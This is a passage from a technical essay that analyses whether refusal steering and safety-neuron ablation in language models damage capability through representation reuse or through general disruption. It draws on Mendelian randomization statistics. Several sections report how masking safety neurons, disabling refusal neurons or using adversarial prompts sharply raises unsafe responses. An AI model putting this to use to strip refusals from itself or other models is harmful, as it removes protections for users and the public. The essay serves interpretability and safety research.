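| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 76.9% |

Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, without amplifying anything, lowered MMLU by only 2.3 points and slightly raised the other two scores, so the SAE itself does not explain the loss. With amplification, scores fell in every MMLU category, including math, and not only in subjects that might provoke a refusal, such as grim historical events.

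### The case for reuse

O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that refusal features may be entangled with general capabilities. A feature that affects whether the model answers a request might also affect how much weight it gives a tentative answer to a factual question. Forcing the feature to a high value would then give later layers wrong information about both. This explanation is consistent with the result that each of the two refusal features lowered all three scores.

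Amplifying a feature can't show that a task depends on it. A fire alarm during an algebra exam would lower scores, even though students don't need the alarm to do algebra. If the task does reuse the feature, setting the feature to zero should also change the scores.

Another of their experiments bears on this indirectly. They multiplied the signal the SAE computed for feature 22373 instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 didn't affect the benchmark scores, and MMLU fell sharply only at factors above 500, so the signal on ordinary exam questions must be very faint. Later layers might still use a faint signal, but a representation the model needs for these questions would probably be more active on them.

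### The case for damage

O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety. The model brought up philosophers when asked unrelated questions, and its benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. The researchers concluded that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering rather than a trade-off between safety and capability. But this is only one comparison, and the philosophy feature may be unusually disruptive.

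Their results for Llama 3.1 8B provide a sharper test, because two features happened to produce exactly the same refusal rate on unsafe requests.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Feature 28305 at 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5% | 7.9% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% |
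| Feature 28305 at 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

Features 28305 and 22992 provide two separate ways to increase refusal, which makes them two instruments for it in the terms of Mendelian randomization. If the increase in refusal caused the loss of math ability, altering either feature should lower GSM8K scores by about the same amount. One lowered them by 2 points and the other by 40, so nearly all of the larger loss must have another cause. The MMLU losses, 5 and 6 points, are close enough that representation reuse could still explain them. However, refusal rate is a poor measure, since two features could produce the same rate by changing different representations.

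The effect of increasing the dose also points to damage. Raising the clamp on feature 28305 from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe requests by only 2 points, but GSM8K fell from 61% to 7%. Refusals were still well short of 100%, so a ceiling doesn't explain why they rose so little. Low doses improved safety with little loss of capability. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped both Phi-3 refusal features at just 4, one kind of automated attack succeeded 13% of the time instead of 54%. MMLU was 3 points lower than in the unsteered model, and GSM8K was 2 points higher.

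The steered Phi-3 chose answer C on MMLU far more often than any other letter. This suggests that the model may have retained the information needed for many of the answers and failed only at selecting a letter. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K has no letters to choose from.

### The missing control

The most helpful experiment would measure how much capability the model normally loses when a feature that hardly affects refusal is amplified just as strongly. O'Brien and colleagues nearly ran it. Their search clamped each of 52 candidate features to 12, and because the SAE's directions all have the same length, each clamp moved the activation by a similar distance. With 40 of the features, the model refused between 45% and 60% of unsafe requests, close to its usual 57.5%. These 40 would make good controls because they are real features with little effect on refusal. But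 the search recorded only refusals, so MMLU and GSM8K would still need to be run with each of the 40 clamped.

If altering the typical control feature also lowered the MMLU score by 30 points, damage would be enough to explain the result. If it lowered the score by only 2 points, something about feature 22373 would be special, and the next step would be to set that feature to zero on the same questions. A large drop in the score would then favor reuse or co-location over damage, while no drop would mean that the model's answers don't normally depend on the feature.

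Random directions would be a less informative control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares random directions with SAE feature directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, only the feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks. A refusal feature could therefore damage math performance without having any special link to math.

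Several methods avoid the capability loss but don't show what causes it. O'Brien and colleagues steered only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe, which largely preserved the benchmark scores. *AlphaSteer* (2025) constructs its steering vector to be close to zero on benign prompts, and its utility scores hold up as the steering gets stronger. Exam questions are benign prompts, so both methods leave the model almost untouched while it answers them, and would preserve the scores equally well whether the loss came from reuse or from nonspecific damage.

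### Can damage change refusal itself?

Damage may change how often a model refuses as well as reduce its capability, so a change in refusals may not be the intended effect. In O'Brien and colleagues' search, clamping the philosophy feature lowered refusals of unsafe requests from 57.5% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 5.8% to 30%, so the model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Some of its replies digressed to Kant or Heidegger, and the classifier that labeled the responses may have counted some of these as refusals.

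*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Steering with the chosen refusal feature raised refusals to 95% and 93% on two sets of unsafe prompts. Damage therefore seems more likely to suppress refusals than to create them, at least in that model, so an increase in refusals is better evidence of a specific effect than a decrease.

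Even an increase in refusals can be misleading when a feature is clamped at a high value. With feature 22992 clamped at 6, Llama scored 3.7% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, yet it still counted as refusing 91% of unsafe requests. Either it had begun to refuse exam questions too, or it could no longer produce a valid answer to anything, in which case its responses to unsafe requests may not have been refusals. *REINS* (2026) aims for coherent refusals, a stricter target for refusal steering, and includes a control that switches off an equal number of randomly chosen SAE features.

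*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that, in most of the models it examines, a steering vector's effect on safety depends on how much the vector overlaps with the refusal direction. If the effect were damage that depended only on how strongly the model was steered, the vector's direction would not matter. Removing the overlap reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The paper suggests this may be because refusal occupies more than one dimension, but some of the remaining effect could also be damage.

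### A shared core of refusal features

Models also refuse for reasons other than danger, such as when a request is incomplete, exceeds the model's abilities, or treats the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some directions were nearly parallel, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes (cosine 0.92), while others were almost perpendicular.

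Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same result. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful prompts and more benign ones, with nearly the same trade-off for each direction. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of benign ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality.

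To explain the similarity, Joad and colleagues looked at SAE features in three layers of Gemma. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones. Of the 16,384 features in each layer's SAE, between 421 and 591 were on all 11 lists, and roughly 1,400 to 1,600 were on at least one. They describe a reusable core of shared refusal features and many others specific to a style or subject. Because the lists are so long, the core probably includes features that only weakly distinguish the prompts.

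Damage is an unlikely explanation for most of these refusals. Steering with random sets of SAE features had much weaker effects, which didn't grow steadily with steering strength. A damaged model would also be unlikely to give a coherent reason for refusing that matches the direction used. The case against damage is weakest for incomplete requests, whose direction produced terse expressions of confusion. Damage could plausibly produce those too, and a classifier might label them refusals.

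The study doesn't show whether the shared core is also used for other tasks. Its "accuracy" is the share of prompts that the model correctly refused or correctly answered, so the study has no measure of math or factual recall, though one would be easy to add. The 11 directions all draw on the same core, so they can't be treated as 11 separate instruments for refusal. If amplifying the core damages the network, all 11 will give similar wrong ratios. Varying the steering method may not help much either. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that different methods of steering refusal act through largely the same circuits, and that their vectors share a small set of important dimensions.

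### Safety neurons and random neurons

Disabling neurons avoids pushing a feature to unnaturally high values, although it can still cause damage. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that matter for safety in models that take both images and text. They compared each neuron's importance on harmful and benign inputs, and kept those that were important only on harmful ones. They then masked either these neurons or random neurons from the same layers in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unsafe-response rates in the table are averages over ten languages. MGSM is a multilingual version of GSM8K, and MM-Vet tests general skills with images.

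| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unsafe responses, risk mainly in image | Unsafe responses, risk mainly in text | MGSM | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random neurons masked | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety neurons masked | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

Masking the safety neurons considerably weakened the model's safeguards but left its other abilities intact. This result differs greatly from O'Brien and colleagues', and general damage can't easily explain it, because that should have lowered the math score too. It also suggests that the model doesn't need these neurons for math or for interpreting images.

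However, part of this specificity comes from how Shi and colleagues selected the neurons. They excluded every neuron that was also highly important on benign inputs, which ruled out any that safety and general ability clearly shared. The experiment shows that a model can have neurons specific to safety, but it can't show how much of the safety mechanism is specific.

Damage that affects only the safety behavior is also harder to rule out than it looks. As with Lu and colleagues' critical neurons, masking the safety neurons probably disturbs the network more than masking random ones, at least on harmful inputs. If refusal is fragile, any large disturbance might have broken it. A stricter control would mask neurons that are equally active on harmful inputs but contribute to something else, such as recognizing the language of the request.

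Shi and colleagues also retrained the model to be safer by adjusting only the safety neurons, which reduced unsafe responses to 6.2% and 5.5%. Adjusting the same number of random neurons worked almost as well, reducing unsafe responses to 7.7% and 7.3%. Evidently, many parts of the network can learn to support refusal, even if the original model relies on only a few.

### When safety neurons start to matter for accuracy

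Training can change how closely safety and capability are linked. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) designed a defense that keeps refusal from depending on a single direction. They found a direction the model relied on to refuse, then trained the model to refuse with that direction removed. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, each time also removing all the earlier directions. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by less than one point. A model can therefore learn to refuse far more reliably with little loss of general ability, which makes it less likely that O'Brien and colleagues' losses were an unavoidable consequence of refusal.

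When Coalson and Hong disabled safety neurons, they could remove most refusals in three of four original models with less than an 8% loss in ordinary accuracy. After the defensive training, removing as many refusals typically reduced accuracy by about 19%. The original Llama 3 8B lost 13%, while the retrained version lost nearly 25% and still refused more often.

Training may have moved refusal into neurons that ordinary tasks also use, which could mean either reuse or co-location. Alternatively, it may have given refusal backups across more of the network, so that removing it requires disabling more neurons, which does more damage whatever they represent. Coalson and Hong interpret the result as redundancy, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Comparing accuracy before and after training with equal numbers of neurons disabled, alongside random sets of the same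 size, would help distinguish the two.

Some of the apparent loss of refusals may also be due to damage. In this experiment, Coalson and Hong detected refusals by how a response began, so a model too impaired to write a sentence would count as having complied. This matters most for the retrained models, which had lost the most accuracy by that point.

A separate test in the same paper gives cleaner evidence about refusal itself. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with a different defense gave harmful responses 82% of the time, and activity along its refusal direction was 96% lower than usual. Restoring that activity reduced harmful responses to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left them at 80%, so the disturbance alone didn't bring back the refusals. But the test doesn't show whether the restored model could still answer harmless questions,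 and adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse those too.

Refusal may also overlap with other concepts. In another comparison, they found the directions by subtracting average activations instead of by optimization, and the retrained Gemma 2 2B scored about 5 points lower on the general benchmarks. They suggest that the simpler directions also contained unrelated concepts, so removing them disrupted those concepts too. That would be a form of co-location, which more precisely chosen directions mostly avoided.

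### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the side effects of steering into three kinds, which helps to explain why these studies seem to disagree. General specificity means that unrelated abilities and fluency survive. Control specificity means that closely related behavior survives, and robust specificity means that this related behavior also survives under unusual conditions, such as adversarial prompts. Each is a difference between the steered model M′ and the original M on some measure m:

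Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

O'Brien and colleagues targeted a model's refusal of unsafe requests and treated answering safe requests as the related behavior. Their steering lacked general specificity, because the model's MMLU score fell, and control specificity, because the model refused far more safe requests. Shi and colleagues' masking experiment did well on general specificity, but the reported tests covered only math and image skills.

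Goyal and Daumé studied the opposite intervention, which makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They applied five steering methods to four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using versions designed to keep the model refusing harmful requests. In 19 of the 20 combinations, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 8 points. Safety on plain harmful requests fell by at most 10 points and sometimes rose. But safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points, and testing specificity only with MMLU and plain harmful requests would have missed this.

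General damage can't easily explain a loss of safety in models that do about as well as before on MMLU and GSM8K. But the adversarial prompts may be a harder test. The original Llama 8B model responded safely to only 55% of them, so many of its refusals may have been so marginal that any disturbance could reverse them. Steering with unrelated features of similar strength would show how many refusals are lost that way.

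The one badly damaged model in the study shows why safety scores should be read alongside a capability score. When Goyal and Daumé steered Qwen 7B with a vector trained directly on example responses, MMLU fell by 29 points and the text became much less fluent. Yet this model's safety fell by only 5 points under adversarial prompts, the smallest drop among the 20 models, and rose by 5 points on plain harmful requests. A classifier scored safety by looking for harmful content, and a model that can barely produce fluent text will produce little of it.

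## When would these estimators mistake damage for reuse, and can that be corrected?

The estimators are most misleading when larger interventions move the readout further and also do more damage. Suppose reading doesn't use the harmfulness representation, but each ablation still lowers the reading score by 2 points per unit of readout it removes, because removing more disturbs the network more. Six ablations that lower the readout by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 units then lower the score by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. The results would be the same if reading did use harmfulness and each unit contributed 2 points to the score.

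No estimator can distinguish damage from reuse when both produce the same numbers. Every ratio here is 2, so the IVW estimate, the weighted median and the weighted mode are all 2. For MR-Egger, the average fall is 1.75 units in the readout and 3.5 points in the score. The slope is 8.75 / 4.375 = 2, and the intercept is 3.5 − 2 × 1.75 = 0. Cochran's Q is also zero, so neither the intercept nor Q reveals the error. Testing four times as many passages would halve the standard errors and make the wrong answer look more certain.

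This is the perfect confounding described earlier, with damage in place of a shared cause. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mendelian randomization accounting for complex correlated horizontal pleiotropy while elucidating shared genetic*, split such a direct effect into a part proportional to the instrument's strength and a remainder:

α(j) = δ·γ(j) + remainder

The slope then estimates β + δ. If δ = 2, the slope is 2 without reuse and 4 when reuse adds 2 points.

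Proportional damage could easily occur in practice. If a researcher removes a quarter, a half and then all of the harmfulness direction, the change in the readout equals the size of the disturbance. Ablating s units of an SAE feature whose direction has a cosine of c with the harmfulness direction lowers the readout by c·s. If the features have similar cosines, the change in the readout again grows with the size of the disturbance. Adding ablations that raise the readout would help only if β is the same whether the readout rises or falls.

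### Size as a second exposure

The remedy is to measure the size of each disturbance and estimate its effect separately. Geneticists do this with multivariable Mendelian randomization. Burgess and Thompson developed the method in *Multivariable Mendelian Randomization* (2015) for cases such as triglycerides, where it is hard to find a genetic variant that doesn't also affect other blood fats. They compare it to a factorial trial, which tests several treatments at once.

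Let s(j) be the size of intervention j, measured as the length of the change it makes to the residual stream. The equation becomes

Γ(j) = β·γ(j) + δ·s(j) + α(j)

where δ is the number of points lost per unit of size, and α(j) is whatever direct effect remains. The multivariable version of IVW finds the β and δ that fit all the interventions best, weighting each by the precision of its effect on the score.

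In the invented example below, a researcher disturbs the network along two random directions that don't change the harmfulness readout, and removes 2 and then 4 units of harmfulness. The last three columns show how much the reading score falls.

| Intervention | Fall in readout | Size | Damage alone | Reuse alone | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, small | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
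| Random direction, large | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove 2 units of harmfulness | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove 4 units of harmfulness | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The harmfulness ablations give the same results in all three columns. Without the random directions, a researcher could only conclude that β + δ = 1.5, which is consistent with β = 0 with δ = 1.5, β = 1.5 with δ = 0, and every split in between.

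The random directions resolve this because they change only the size. Under damage alone, the small random direction causes a 3-point loss for 2 units of size, so δ is 1.5. Removing 2 units of harmfulness should then cause a 3-point loss through its size alone. That is the entire observed loss, so β is zero. Under reuse alone, the random directions cause no loss, so δ is zero and β is 1.5. In the last column, δ is 0.5 and β is 1.

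*An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization in the single-sample and two-sample summary* (Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2018) states that the method needs at least as many instruments as exposures. The two harmfulness ablations meet that requirement but still can't separate the effects. *Pleiotropy robust methods for multivariable Mendelian randomization* (Grant and Burgess, 2020) states the stronger condition that the table of instrument effects must have full column rank, meaning that no exposure's column can be a combination of the others. The harmfulness ablations fail this condition because both columns contain 2 and 4. Adding the random directions makes the columns different.

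In an ordinary analysis, the random directions couldn't serve as instruments because they don't affect the exposure, so computing their ratios would mean dividing by zero. They become usable if the researcher first fits a line through the origin that predicts the readout changes from the sizes, and keeps the remainders, the part of each change that the line doesn't explain. *MVMRmode* (Woolf, Gill and colleagues, 2024) uses this step to extend the mode-based estimator to several exposures. Here the slope is 0.5 and the remainders are −1, −2, 1 and 2. Under reuse, the same step applied to the score changes leaves −1.5, −3, 1.5 and 3, so all four ratios are 1.5. Under damage, the score remainders are all zero, and so are the ratios.

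A median or a mode of these adjusted ratios is less sensitive to a single ablation with an unrelated side effect. In simulations by Woolf and colleagues, the usual mode-based estimator was too variable to be much use here, and a contamination mixture version was more precise. But the weighted median did better than the mixture version when a moderate share of the side effects ran mostly in one direction. Since ablation damage nearly always lowers scores, the median seems the better choice for a network.

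When the sizes match exactly, as in the table, the researcher can skip the regression and subtract the random-direction loss from the harmfulness-ablation loss. This works even if damage isn't proportional to size. The regression is for interventions whose size can't be matched, such as ablating a whole attention head.

### How the controls can fail

Disturbing a random direction may do less damage than disturbing a real feature of the same size, as an earlier section explained. Suppose reading doesn't use harmfulness, and it loses 1.5 points per unit of size when any real feature is disturbed but only 0.5 when a random direction is. The four losses are then 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same as in the column where reuse accounts for two thirds of the loss. The regression would give β = 1, although the true value is zero. Running controls with unrelated features as well as random directions would show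 how large this error is.

Controls that resemble the targeted ablations too closely cause a different problem, an imprecise estimate of β. Suppose the researcher replaces the random directions with interventions of sizes 2 and 4 that lower the readout by 1.8 and 3.6. The columns are no longer identical, so the regression has a solution. But the part of the readout not explained by intervention size shrinks to a tenth of what it was, which makes the standard error of β ten times as large.

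The usual measure of instrument strength would miss this. Geneticists use an F-statistic, which compares the instruments' effects on an exposure with the noise in those effects, and consider instruments weak when it is below 10. The ordinary F-statistic in this example is about 900 if each readout change has a standard error of 0.1 and the sizes are known exactly. Sanderson, Spiller and Bowden (2021), in *Testing and correcting for weak and pleiotropic instruments in two‐sample multivariable Mendelian*, derived a conditional version that counts only the variation left after accounting for the other exposures. The conditional F-statistic is about 3 here and would be above 300 with the original random directions.

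This happens with real data too. Sanderson, Spiller and Bowden examined 150 variants associated with 118 substances in the blood, and found that the variants couldn't strongly predict several substances from the same subgroup at once, although the individual F-statistics were fairly high. Weak instruments bias the estimate toward zero in a single-exposure analysis with separate samples, but with several exposures the bias can go in any direction, so it could create apparent reuse.

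Better estimators reduce the bias. Grant, Patel and Burgess (2026), in *Multivariable Mendelian Randomization With Weak Instruments*, simulated data with ordinary F-statistics between about 10 and 20 but conditional F-statistics between 0.5 and 3.4. Their Bayesian method, MVMR-Pony, models the uncertainty in the instruments' effects on the exposures. It had less bias and more accurate false-positive rates than existing methods. In a network, though, running better controls is probably easier than correcting an analysis that used poor ones.

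Using the rise in perplexity as the second exposure, instead of size, can remove part of a real effect, just as matching lesions on perplexity can. Suppose losing one unit of harmfulness directly lowers the reading score by 1 point. It also raises perplexity by 0.5, and each unit of perplexity lowers the score by 2 points. The total effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, but a multivariable analysis estimates only the direct effect, 1 point. Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues found this difference whenever the second exposure lay on the path from the first to the outcome. The size of an upstream disturbance doesn't have this problem, because the readout can't change it.

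### An earlier representation that feeds both behaviors

Even a perfect correction for size doesn't remove the effects of a shared upstream cause, such as the representation of who does what to whom. Geneticists call such side effects correlated pleiotropy and have developed several methods for handling them.

*Mendelian randomization analysis for attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes one of them, CAUSE, which compares two models of the same data. The sharing model sets the causal effect to zero and attributes the association to other pathways, including a shared factor, while the causal model lets the effect take any value. The researcher accepts a causal effect only if the causal model predicts the data better.

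Cheng and colleagues' method, MR-CUE, estimates the probability that each variant acts through a shared factor, and gives most weight to variants that probably don't. In their study of the effect of body mass index on triglycerides, those variants gave an estimate of 0.262 and the others gave −0.655. In their simulations, the false-positive rates of IVW and MR-Egger rose as the correlation between the variants' strength and side effects increased, while MR-CUE's stayed at the intended level.

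According to *A Bayesian approach to Mendelian randomization using summary statistics in the univariable* (Grant and Burgess, 2024), CAUSE and MR-CUE assume that a variant affects the exposure either directly or only through the shared factor. This assumption may fail in a network, where an early head could easily do both, by adding to the harmfulness direction itself and also supplying the who-does-what information that later layers use to compute harmfulness. The paper's own method, MR-Horse, allows this. It gives each variant its own direct effect, which may correlate with the variant's strength, and shrinks most of these effects toward zero.

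Statistics alone still can't identify which group of instruments is valid. If five early heads have a ratio of 2 and three features near the readout have a ratio of zero, a method that uses the largest group's ratio will return 2. But the researcher also knows where each component is. The late features act after the paths to harmfulness and reading have split, so their ratio is more reliable, just as the variant in the C-reactive protein gene was more reliable than the other 19.

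The researcher can also measure the earlier representation and add it to the regression as another exposure. Suppose ablating an early head lowers the who-does-what readout by 3 units, the harmfulness readout by 2 units and the reading score by 4 points. Ablating a late feature lowers only the harmfulness readout, also by 2 units. Because the reading score doesn't change in the second ablation, the regression estimates β as zero and attributes all 4 points to who-does-what, at 1.33 points per unit.

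This requires knowing what to measure. *Exploiting horizontal pleiotropy to search for causal pathways within a Mendelian randomization* (Cho, Haycock and colleagues, 2020) uses outliers to find candidate traits. In its analysis of blood pressure and heart disease, 7 of 157 variants were strong outliers. A database search found 69 other traits associated with those seven variants, and 15 of these traits, including height and cholesterol, seemed to affect heart disease. A researcher with an outlying ablation could similarly check which SAE features it changes. With thousands of features to search, some will match by chance, so each candidate needs its own new experiment.

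Cho and colleagues' simulations are also evidence against simply deleting outliers. No method was reliable in all 47 scenarios, but removing outliers ranked worst on average, partly because the outliers are sometimes the only valid instruments. Adjusting the outliers for the side routes found in the search ranked best on average.

### Several real mechanisms

Ratios can also disagree because the instruments change different parts of the exposure, as with the readout that combines violence and fraud. *A Latent Mixture Model for Heterogeneous Causal Mechanisms in Mendelian Randomization* (Iong, Zhao and Chen, 2020) shows that this produces clusters of ratios even if every instrument is valid, and that side routes shared by groups of variants produce the same clusters.

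Suppose the violence component contributes 3 points per unit and the fraud component contributes nothing. If all features are equally precise, the median ratio is 3 with five violence features and four fraud features, but zero with four violence features and five fraud features. The result therefore mostly reflects which features the researcher happened to include.

Clustering methods find such groups. Iong and colleagues' method, MR-Path, fits a mixture of slopes, and for HDL cholesterol and heart disease, two groups of variants fit much better than a single line. MR-Clust, by Foley, Mason and colleagues (2020), groups variants with similar ratios, with a null cluster for variants that have no effect and a junk cluster for those that fit nowhere else. To guard against chance groupings, *Disentangling the divergent causal pathways underlying the association between body mass index* counted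 a cluster only if at least four variants each had a probability of 0.8 or more of belonging to it. By that standard, establishing two clusters would take at least eight ablations, so a study with six could not do it.

A cluster may reflect a distinct mechanism or a side route. In a study of body mass index and diabetes, MR-Path found a group of variants that seemed to link higher body mass index with less diabetes. *Using Mendelian randomization to discover biological mechanisms* (Zhao, 2023) suggests that these variants may act on insulin by a side route. For a network, the next step would be to enter the narrower readouts suggested earlier as separate exposures. If each group of features then moves mainly its own readout, and the adjusted ratios agree within each group, different mechanisms are a good explanation. If the ratios still disagree, side routes are more likely.

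### Overlapping features and selected features

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) shows how much several smaller mistakes can matter. It uses simulated data on two nearby proteins whose true effects on a disease are 0.30 and 0.20. The genetic variants are linked, the first round of data exaggerates the strongest associations, and a hidden third protein also affects the disease.

| Analysis | Protein A | Protein B |
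|---|---|---|
| Full analysis | 0.293 | 0.222 |
| Each protein on its own | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Linked variants treated as independent | 0.293 | 0.443 |
| Effects taken from the screening data | 0.187 | 0.211 |
| Hidden third protein ignored | 0.321 | 0.334 |
| MR-Egger-style intercept | 0.240 | 0.169 |

Analyzing each protein alone overstates both effects, because each estimate includes part of the other protein's effect. Treating linked variants as independent doesn't change protein A's estimate but doubles protein B's, so this kind of error can be hard to notice. The intercept doesn't remove the third protein's influence, because that influence is concentrated in a few neighborhoods of variants rather than constant across all of them. The full analysis found these neighborhoods by looking for groups of variants that the model fitted badly.

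Overlapping SAE features resemble linked variants, except that ablating a feature actually changes its neighbors, while a linked variant only appears to have its neighbor's effect. Better weights don't undo this change. If features A and B overlap, the researcher can ablate only the part of A that is perpendicular to B, or add B's readout as an exposure.

Ablations must be chosen on separate passages because of the winner's curse, a selection bias that the screening data illustrate. In OpenAI's simulation, the first round inflated the strongest associations by 60%, and using them cut protein A's estimate by more than a third. In a network, that error would hide reuse. If the researcher instead selects ablations for their effect on the reading score rather than the readout, chance losses count as real ones and the error overstates reuse. Selection bias also makes the controls unfair, because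 the ten most harmful of 144 heads will look more harmful to ablate than ten random heads on the passages used to choose them, even if all 144 are equally important.

Features with large effects tend to be the ones whose ablation disturbs the network most, so selecting them makes it more likely that readout changes and damage rise together. Measuring everything again on new passages corrects for chance in the selection, but not for this problem, which only controls of equal size can address.

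### Thresholds and compensation

The regression assumes that damage grows linearly with the size of the disturbance, but a network may tolerate small disturbances and then fail abruptly, as LLaVA did when it lost a fifth neuron. Suppose reading doesn't use harmfulness, disturbances up to size 3 have no effect, and larger ones lower the score by 6 points. With random directions of sizes 2 and 4, the four losses are 0, 6, 0 and 6, and the regression correctly gives β = 0.

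Now suppose the researcher is more cautious and uses random directions of sizes 1 and 2. The losses are 0, 0, 0 and 6. The regression gives δ = 0 and β = 1.2, so it mistakes pure damage for pure reuse. Controls therefore have to cover the same range of sizes as the targeted ablations, because the regression has no information about damage at sizes that no control has reached.

Compensation can produce a threshold in reuse itself. If later layers make up for a small loss of harmfulness but not a large one, removing 2 units might not affect performance and removing 4 might lower it by 6 points, while removing the same amounts along random directions has no effect. The regression again gives β = 1.2. This time reuse is real, but 1.2 points per unit doesn't match the effect at either dose. The matched differences, 0 and 6, are more informative. More generally, Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues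 point out that with valid instruments, nonlinearity makes the estimated size of an effect unreliable but doesn't create an effect where there is none.

Factorial trials can check whether the effects add up. The researcher removes 2 units of harmfulness and, in the same run, disturbs a perpendicular random direction by 2 units, for a combined size of √8, or about 2.8. If damage alone lowers the score by 1.5 points per unit of size, the loss should be about 4.2 points. If reuse alone is responsible, the loss should stay at 3 points. A loss of 10 points would mean that each disturbance makes the other worse, so neither β nor δ would have a simple meaning.

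### Directions that behavior can't identify

All of this takes the harmfulness direction as given. If the researcher chose it because steering along it changes refusals, many other directions might have done equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For a small push v, the change in the model's output is approximately J·v, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each activation. If J·u = 0 for some other direction u, then

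J·(v + u) = J·v

so v and v + u steer identically, and behavior can't show which one the model uses.

They tested this with five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama model and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores of the generated text by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two standard ways of finding a steering vector gave vectors whose cosines with each other were between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores still differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) similarly found that seven types of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

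The experiments are weaker than the argument. The perpendicular vectors changed the model's raw output scores, in Qwen by about as much as the steering vector did, so they were not directions that leave the output unchanged. And two vectors that point in partly opposite directions may have the same effect because neither has much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that activations vary along only 57 to 139 dimensions, out of thousands, but their 200 prompts can reveal at most about 200 dimensions if each prompt supplies one vector. They acknowledge that they didn't check the dimensions they found against J.

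The argument still matters for the estimators, because adding u to v changes the readout but not the effect of steering. Suppose ablating a head lowers the reading score by 3 points, the readout along v by 2 units, and the readout along v + u by 0.5 units. The ratio of score loss to readout loss is then 1.5 for v and 6 for v + u, and steering experiments can't determine which direction to use. Measuring the size of the disturbance has a similar weakness, because a large disturbance along u does no harm but makes δ look too small.

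As suggested earlier, calibrating the readout against people's ratings at least gives the numbers a fixed meaning. The researcher can then repeat the analysis with several directions that predict the ratings of new passages equally well. If β is clearly positive for some directions and zero for others, the result depends on the choice of readout.

### An order of analysis

These corrections depend on each other, so the order matters. A researcher could proceed as follows:

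1. Fix the readout, the reading score and the main analysis before running any ablations. Calibrate the readout on passages reserved for that purpose.
2. Choose ablations of several kinds and from several layers, including some close to the readout. Keep one from each group of near-duplicates.
3. For each ablation, add controls in the same layer and of the same size, using both random directions and unrelated features.
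4. On new passages, measure the changes in the readout, the score and any earlier representation that might feed both behaviors. Use separate passages for the readout and the score.
5. Subtract the loss under each matched control, then fit the regression with size as a second exposure. Check the conditional F-statistic before interpreting β.
6. Compare the regression with the weighted median, and look for differences between layers, kinds of ablation and individual components.
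7. Restore the harmfulness readout after some of the upstream ablations, with the control for restoration described earlier, and see whether the score recovers.

The table gives the conclusion that each pattern would support.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The conditional F-statistic is below 10 | None yet; the study needs controls that differ more from the targeted ablations |
| Ablations do no more harm than unrelated features of equal size | Damage is enough to explain the loss |
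| They do more harm than random directions, but not more than unrelated features | Disturbing any real feature harms reading, so there is no evidence of reuse |
| One or two components account for the extra harm | Co-location in those components is likely |
| Only early components do extra harm | The behaviors probably share an earlier representation |
| Two groups of ablations have different ratios | The readout may combine several things, and a single β would be misleading |
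| Extra harm follows the readout across layers and kinds of ablation, and restoration reverses it | Reading reuses what the readout measures, at least on passages like these |

A β near zero rules out reuse only if the estimate is precise. Suppose a developer would change plans if reuse had an effect of 0.5 points per unit. An estimate of 0.1 with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.4 would exclude an effect that large, but an interval from −2 to 2.2 would not.
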